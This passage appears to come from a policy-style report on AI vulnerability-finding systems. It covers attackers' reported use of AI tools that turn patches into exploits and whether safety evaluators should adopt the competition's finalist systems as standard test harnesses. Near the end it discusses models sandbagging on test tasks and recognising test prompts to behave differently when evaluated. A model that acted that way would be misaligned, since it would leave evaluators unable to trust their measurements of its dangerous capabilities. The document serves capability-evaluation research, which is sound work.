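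### What attackers are known to have used

The most advanced case so far is an attack system that Google calls exploit_agent. Google's analysts believe it carried out the first cyberattack with no human involvement at any stage (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system compares widely used software before and after an update, works out which flaw the update fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. It uses both frontier models and models on the attackers' own hardware. The victims appear to have been mainly French websites in media, entertainment and education.

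Like a finalist system in a delta scan, exploit_agent starts from a code change. But it looks for flaws that developers have just fixed, and it attacks real servers instead of stopping at a crash. Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, adds that it works on web applications. Many of these are written in languages the finalist systems don't support.

Attackers have also used several open-source tools designed for authorised security testing. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) covers the first case in this table, Riley the next two and Google Threat Intelligence Group the last:

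| Tool | Reported use |
|---|---|
| CyberStrikeAI | Taking over networks at educational organisations in Africa and Latin America |
| CAIRN | An intrusion in the US aerospace sector |
| PentAGI, customised | Scanning a wide range of organisations in Asia for flaws |
| Hexstrike and Strix | Targeting a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform |

In late November 2026, the Italian and Swiss cybersecurity agencies warned about attacks using the tools CyberStrikeAI, CAIRN, PentAGI, ARTEX and DeepSeek Harness. None of these tools is a finalist system. Some attackers need only general-purpose AI. CyberInsider describes an attacker who broke into an organisation's cloud systems using an AI coding chatbot with a prompt and a set of prepared instructions.

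Attackers adopted some of these tools quickly. ARTEX became public in July 2026 (Marchive, 2026, *Test d’intrusion*), and by September a wave of attacks involving ARTEX and similar tools had appeared in Asia (Marchive, 2026, *La vague de l’AI agentique offensive s’étend*). The finalist systems have been public since August 2025. If they were as convenient for attackers as ARTEX, someone would probably have reported attackers using them by now.

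However, this is fairly weak evidence that nobody has used them. An attacker would run a finalist system on their own computers, against a copy of the source code, so the victim's logs would contain no trace of it. The victim would see only the finished exploit, which could look the same however the attacker had found the flaw. Tools that attack live networks are much easier to notice, and Google says unsupervised agents leave an especially noisy trail. Google also sees only misuse of its own services and incidents it investigates or tracks, so other AI developers or governments may know of cases that it doesn't.

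Investigators can sometimes tell that AI helped to write an exploit. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described what it believed was the first case of criminals using AI to write an exploit for a previously unknown flaw. The exploit script contained an invented severity score and textbook-style explanations, both typical of a language model. The flaw let someone who already had a valid password bypass the second login step in a web-based administration tool. It came from a mistaken assumption in the program's logic and didn't cause a crash, so a finalist system would probably have missed it.

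### The dispute over releasing the systems

DARPA released the systems so that defenders could find and fix flaws before attackers found them. This can work even if both sides use the same software, because they will find many of the same flaws. If a system finds a particular flaw in half of its runs, and a defender runs it once before an attacker does the same, there is a 25% chance that only the attacker finds the flaw. If the defender runs it three times first, the chance falls to about 6%. Fuzzers tend to find the same flaws every time, which makes the defender's head start more valuable.

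The calculation assumes that a defender examines the project, that the patch is correct and that users install it. Users often don't install updates quickly enough. Riley describes two flaws in PaperCut, software for managing printers, that attackers were already exploiting in late August 2026. Researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day of the flaws becoming public. Three days later, a campaign that probably also used language models to write its exploits hit hundreds of organisations.

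Attackers can also use a patch to locate the flaw it fixes. Google believes that they may find it more efficient to use models to exploit recently patched flaws than to search for unknown ones. If defenders use the finalist systems to produce more patches, attackers may therefore have more flaws to exploit with tools such as exploit_agent until users update. Leaving the flaws unfixed would hardly be safer, but the benefit of finding them depends on how quickly users install the fixes. Attackers who act quickly can still fail. After the developers of PHP, a language used on many websites, fixed two flaws in October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but Otto reports that most didn't work.

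Attackers also have less work to do than defenders, who must check that each patch is correct and persuade a maintainer to accept it. An attacker needs only one flaw that works and can ignore the patching half of the system. In the final, the systems patched fewer than half of the unknown flaws they found. OpenAI has argued that fixing flaws has replaced finding them as the hardest part of security, according to Mascellino. If so, a public tool that is better at finding flaws than fixing them helps attackers more than DARPA intended, although its patching agents do address the harder task.

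It is too late to reverse the release of the finalist systems. ThreatBook, the Chinese company that acquired CyberStrikeAI in September 2026, withdrew the open-source version in November after criminals used it. By then, people had made over 1,300 copies on GitHub, and The Hacker News found that some independent copies were still available after the withdrawal. The finalist systems have been public for much longer and their licences allow redistribution, so removing the official copies would mostly inconvenience defenders and researchers.

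### What the release adds now

General AI tools have made the release matter less than it might have in 2025. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes finding a critical flaw in six hours with two free AI models. The flaw was in an add-on that more than 40,000 sites use with WordPress, the website software. None of the finalist systems would have been suitable, because WordPress add-ons are written mainly in PHP.

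More skilled attackers can build their own software around a model. Johnson describes an experiment in which Anthropic had agents search 15 open-source projects for flaws. Agents working separately found 21, while agents that coordinated and shared information found 266 and used about four times as many tokens. Organising agents well can therefore still make a large difference with newer models, but attackers can do this without a finalist system's code.

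Attackers are exploiting more previously unknown flaws, but the timing doesn't suggest that the systems' release caused the increase. According to Otto, Google counted an average of eight per month in 2025, 11 per month earlier in 2026, and 22 in August 2026. The largest increase came about a year after the systems became public, when much stronger models were available. The counts don't show which tools attackers used to find the flaws, or whether they used AI.

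The release probably adds little for an attacker who has a leading model and a way around its filters. It could add more for a patient, technically skilled group that uses an open-weight model to search C libraries, because the fuzzers would make up for some of the model's weaknesses. Such a group could already combine public fuzzers with a model, but the finalist systems would save it some of the engineering work.

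## Should safety assessments adopt them as standard equipment?

A safety evaluator could make a finalist system the standard elicitation harness for every new model, or add one as an extra test alongside the usual general agent. It could also adopt OSS-CRS and its benchmark, CRSBench, without the finalist systems.

| Option | Run | Maintain | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard system | Every new model in the same finalist system | A frozen copy, its model settings and its prompts | One main score, the system's version, the budget and the number of breakdowns |
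| Extra test | A general agent and a finalist system on the same flaws | Both set-ups, with equal budgets | Both scores, and the flaws that only one set-up found |
| Shared framework | A general agent inside OSS-CRS | The framework and a supply of unpublished flaws in OSS-Fuzz format | The agent's score and version, beside the result of plain fuzzing |

If safety assessments adopt one system as the standard, their results will depend on its design. Judging by PatchBench, an institute would have found the same model much less capable with RoboDuck than with Buttercup, and less capable with either than with OpenHands.

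Testing with a finalist system as well as a general agent requires two sets of trials for every flaw. If the finalist system finds fewer flaws than the agent, little harm is done, because the evaluator can still rely on the agent's score.

The shared framework, OSS-CRS, takes the least work because it already includes several general agents and a plain fuzzer. OpenSSF's starter example for CRSBench runs part of Atlantis with no model connected, so getting the no-model result takes almost no extra preparation.

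### Standard tests and best-effort tests

A fixed elicitation harness is useful for comparing models over time. Suppose last year's model found 40% of a set of flaws using last year's harness, and this year's model finds 60% using this year's harness. If the new model would have found only 50% with the old harness, half of the improvement came from the harness, and only a test with the old harness can show this. But someone who wants to know what an attacker could do this year needs the 60% figure.

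Changing the elicitation harness can easily affect results as much as switching models. *Frontier Lag* cites METR's finding that, on some tasks, better elicitation changed results much more than a new model version did. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of SWE-bench Verified with little elicitation and 62% with a lot.

Updating an agent doesn't reliably improve it. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a test of 35 successive releases of one coding agent, Qwen Code CLI, with the same model in each. Scores ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant upward trend. The test had only 50 tasks, so some of that variation is probably due to chance. Still, an evaluator who installs the latest release before each test could mistake a change in the agent for a change in the model.

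If a fixed elicitation harness restricts strong models more than weak ones, as some of the finalist systems' workflows seem to, it will make progress look slower than it is.

Evaluators' guidance mostly treats standard and best-effort testing as serving different purposes. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the UK, the US and the EU, advises evaluators always to score models' answers in the same way. How far they should standardise prompts and settings depends on whether they want a comparison or the model's best performance. The network formally excludes tests of agents from this guidance but says many of the practices apply to them.

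In its guidelines, METR (2024) recommends a best-effort approach, in which evaluators give the model the best available tools and scaffolding and use whichever version scores highest. METR calls these recommendations informed guesses because it had not yet tried the full procedure.

AISI has standardised the procedure for elicitation experiments instead of choosing one tool. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes its shared checklist, which covers setting a baseline, running a pilot study and reporting failures as well as successes. AISI also says that current elicitation methods often transfer poorly between models and tasks, which is a reason to doubt that one tool would work for everything.

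The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers developers of the most capable general-purpose models, also leans towards best effort. Signatories should use at least state-of-the-art methods unless a less advanced one can conclusively rule out a risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the code also requires developers to match the ability of likely misusers to elicit a model's capabilities. A developer that tested a model only in a 2025 finalist system would struggle to meet that requirement, now that general agents have done better with the same model.

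*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, lets developers describe a "standard elicitation condition" once for several tests. But it warns that only the best available elicitation can show the upper end of a model's ability.

The systemd flaw from the final shows why one tool may not serve both purposes. If a new model writes a correct PoV for it and the system rejects the PoV after running it only once, METR would call this a spurious failure, which the evaluator should repair or count as a success. But an evaluator comparing this year's model with last year's can't correct the result for the new model alone, and would have to either repair the checker and rerun last year's model or leave the fault in place for both.

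Assessors may therefore do better to track trends with a simple agent kept unchanged, and to use whatever set-up works best when measuring the most a model can do. A finalist system could be useful for measuring that maximum if it finds flaws that other set-ups miss.

All this guidance concerns elicitation in general, and nobody appears to have publicly recommended a finalist system as a standard safety test. Those who write about reusing these systems mostly want to improve security tools. Chin and colleagues want researchers to be able to compare the systems and combine their techniques. Diecks calls OSS-CRS a "standard orchestration framework", meaning a common way to run such systems, not a standard test of models. Shen and colleagues, who criticised the older workflows in PatchBench, were comparing patching tools.

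### The case for adoption

A common system would make results from different laboratories easier to compare. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) warns that published hacking benchmarks differ in their tasks, their scaffolds and what they count as success. Set-ups can differ even within a single set of results. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a project that trains models for hacking, ran its own models and other open models in one version of Claude Code, but used developers' reported scores for closed models. A gap between an open model and a closed one could therefore come from the model or from the set-up.

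Assessors could make their results comparable by agreeing on any public agent, though, not necessarily Atlantis, and a simple one might be enough. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product did better than METR's own default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those scaffolds lets the model act, see the result and act again. METR measured the length of tasks that models can complete, not their ability to find flaws, so a system with fuzzers might still help.

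Laboratories can also learn from each other without using identical tools. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), evaluators from the UK, the EU and Australia tested the same two open models on the same two hacking benchmarks, but each group changed different parts of the set-up, such as the instructions or the tools the model could use. This shows how much a result depends on the set-up, which evaluators could not see if they all used a single standard system.

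Public code lets evaluators repeat a test years later. Chin and colleagues archived a release of OSS-CRS in May 2026, with the settings for running Atlantis. An evaluator could use that copy for every test and publish the configuration file so another laboratory could reproduce the set-up.

The scores would still vary from run to run. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton University point out that one model can fail consistently on the same tasks while another with the same average score fails unpredictably. They used five runs per task in their own research. For a safety evaluator, the unpredictable model may be more worrying, because an attacker can try again.

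A frozen copy also keeps its security holes, so an institute with early access to an unreleased model would have good reason to run that copy only on a closed network.

Another advantage of OSS-CRS is that it can cut off each system at a set spending limit. Chin and colleagues point out that a result achieved with $50 means something different from the same result achieved with $500. But a limit can also penalise a model for the agent software around it. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the choice of agent changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40, while success rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points. Under a tight limit, the agent that uses more tokens would run out of money first and make its model look weak. Evaluators could guard against this by reporting results at two or three budgets.

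Outsiders already have the finalist systems, and this is the argument for adoption most specific to these systems. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one developer's policy, which calls for elicitation resources that reflect those of the attackers the developer is worried about. AISI likewise adjusts its experiments to the skills and computing power of different kinds of attacker.

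But general agents are just as available. An evaluator who wants to know what outsiders can do should start with them and add a finalist system, perhaps with open-weight models, where it might raise the result.

### The case against, and some replies

The most basic objection is that the systems test only a small part of hacking, so a model could do badly in one and still be good at taking over a company's network.

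A narrow test can still be useful if the evaluator labels it as narrow. Finding flaws in open-source code is a serious ability, and according to Chin and colleagues the OSS-Fuzz format covers more than 1,000 projects. These points support using a finalist system's score as an extra test, but not as the main measure of a model's hacking ability.

Upkeep is a problem for all three options. OpenSSF's notes from one meeting in May 2026 list several changes, including new set-up commands and different default settings for the model gateway. OSS-CRS was still a sandbox project, the entry level at OpenSSF, when Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) presented it in August. An evaluator could freeze one version for a year, then run an old model in both the old and new versions to see how much the update changed the score. That is manageable for one framework but much harder for seven separate systems with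 little or no support.

The prompts are also out of date. Evaluators can rewrite them, but if two laboratories each rewrite Atlantis's prompts, they are no longer running the same test. To keep the test the same, they would have to share the new prompts or accept an untuned system.

Rewriting prompts also uses up test questions. The International Network recommends tuning on different items from those used for the final score, and suggests 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for scoring as a rough starting point. With the 63 planted flaws from the competition final, that would leave only 13 to 19 for scoring, far too few to measure a modest gain. CRSBench's 315 flaws would leave between 63 and 95. The network says the right split depends on the case, so an evaluator who changes the prompts only slightly could keep more flaws for scoring.

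Developers might tune their models to a known test, which keeping the flaws secret can partly prevent. People who want the *CRSBench Dataset* must agree not to train models on it, and it contains canary strings, distinctive pieces of text that can reveal whether a model was trained on the data. Users can also download the projects without the answers. NIST, the US standards agency, goes further in a testing programme announced in July 2026. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that model developers have no access to the test data. The programme starts with models that handle images and text, in areas such as genomics, but a government institute could do the same with software flaws.

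Even if a test uses secret flaws, a developer could train a model to do well with a particular system. Atlantis's prompts and tools are public, so the developer could train the model to use them on other flaws. The model's score in Atlantis would then rise more than its ability with other systems or on its own.

Tests can also understate a model's ability. METR notes that outside evaluators may worry that a developer has adjusted a model to fail the specific test tasks while keeping most of the underlying ability. A model might also recognise the prompts of a well-known public system and behave as it does in tests. Trying several set-ups makes both problems easier to detect, which is an argument against relying on any single standard system.

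### When a low score is reassuring

A low score in an official test could give people false confidence that they have seen the model's limit. How much a failed test should reassure anyone depends on the test. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) uses two rates to explain this: *q*₁ is the chance that the test succeeds if the model has the ability, and *q*₀ is the chance that it succeeds if the model lacks it. By Bayes' rule, a failed test multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by

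(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀).

If a capable model passes a test 90% of the time and an incapable one never does, a failure cuts the odds that the model is capable to a tenth of what they were. In a finalist system, the fuzzers can succeed without the model. Suppose they find a certain flaw in 75% of runs on their own, and a capable model raises this to 80%. A failed run then multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.25, or 0.8, which is hardly any evidence. A success would be weak evidence too. Flaws that fuzzing almost never finds are much better for testing the model.

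To estimate *q*₁, an evaluator needs a positive control, meaning a model known to have the ability. Claude Opus 4.6 could serve as one, since it found 47 of 51 flaws from the final when run in Claude Code. If Opus 4.6 found only 25 of them inside a finalist system, the evaluator could learn little about a newer model from a similar score. METR also recommends trying the whole procedure on a reference model.

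METR also suggests asking another team to try to beat the first team's score. A finalist system could make this second attempt cheaply, and it searches differently from a general agent. Finding several new flaws would show that the first score was too low, while finding none would give the evaluator slightly more reason to trust it.

### Conditions for adopting a system

A finalist system should meet stricter conditions to become standard equipment than to serve as an extra test. It should find clearly more flaws than a general agent that uses the same model and the same total budget, including computing. The flaws should be unpublished, and the evaluator should set the required gain before seeing any results.

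A gain of 10 percentage points on 100 new flaws would be a reasonable requirement. If the system finds 15 flaws that the agent misses, and the agent finds 5 that the system misses, the gain is 10 points. Its 95% interval is about 1.5 to 18.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Detecting a gain of 5 points would take around 300 flaws.

Testing each of the two set-ups three times on 100 flaws would take 600 trials. At CRSBench's limit of $30 per trial, model use would cost at most $18,000 for each model tested, and computing would add about $3,000. Writing 100 flaws would be harder. The organisers of the final needed only 63, so several institutes might have to share the work.

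A standard system should also meet three other conditions:

- The gain appears with models from at least two developers, since the teams wrote their prompts for particular models.
- The system accepts a known PoV for every test flaw and completes at least 95% of its runs without a breakdown.
- The model adds at least 10 points to what the system finds with the model switched off.

An extra test is worth adding if it finds more new flaws than the evaluator would get by spending the same money on more trials of the general agent, even if it doesn't beat the agent on average. In CRSBench, the combined fuzzer and agent recovered 12 flaws, which would be a reason to add the combination if extra trials of the agent alone had found, say, 4.

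The shared framework, OSS-CRS, is worth adopting if a general agent does as well inside it as outside. It doesn't have to improve the agent's results, because its job is to run tests fairly. But it places its own limits on agents, so it is worth checking that they don't do worse inside it.

Judging by the PatchBench results, the systems' patching parts would not meet these conditions now. Patching may also be a poor way to compare strong models. When OpenSSF tested three general agents on CRSBench, each with a different company's model, all three produced patches that passed the checks in 86–87% of trials. The parts that find flaws could still meet the conditions, but someone would have to run the comparison first.

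### When to retire one

A system that was worth adopting may stop being useful as models improve. Evaluators could repeat the comparison on new flaws with each major generation of models, and retire the system when the 95% interval for its gain falls entirely below 10 points twice in a row. If each set-up found 5 of 100 flaws that the other missed, the gain would be zero and the interval would run from about −6 to 6, which would count as one of the two results needed to retire the system. An interval from −2 to 14 would not count, because the gain might still be 10 points or more.

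The rule shouldn't apply when a test has become so easy that no system could add 10 points. The evaluator should then write harder flaws before deciding. The evaluator should also check weaker models separately, because a system might no longer help the best closed models but still help an open-weight one.

Retiring a standard system also breaks the series of scores. The evaluator can connect the old series to the new one by running the same two or three models in both set-ups. If those models score about 15 points higher in the new one, readers will know not to credit a 15-point rise to better models when the set-up changes.
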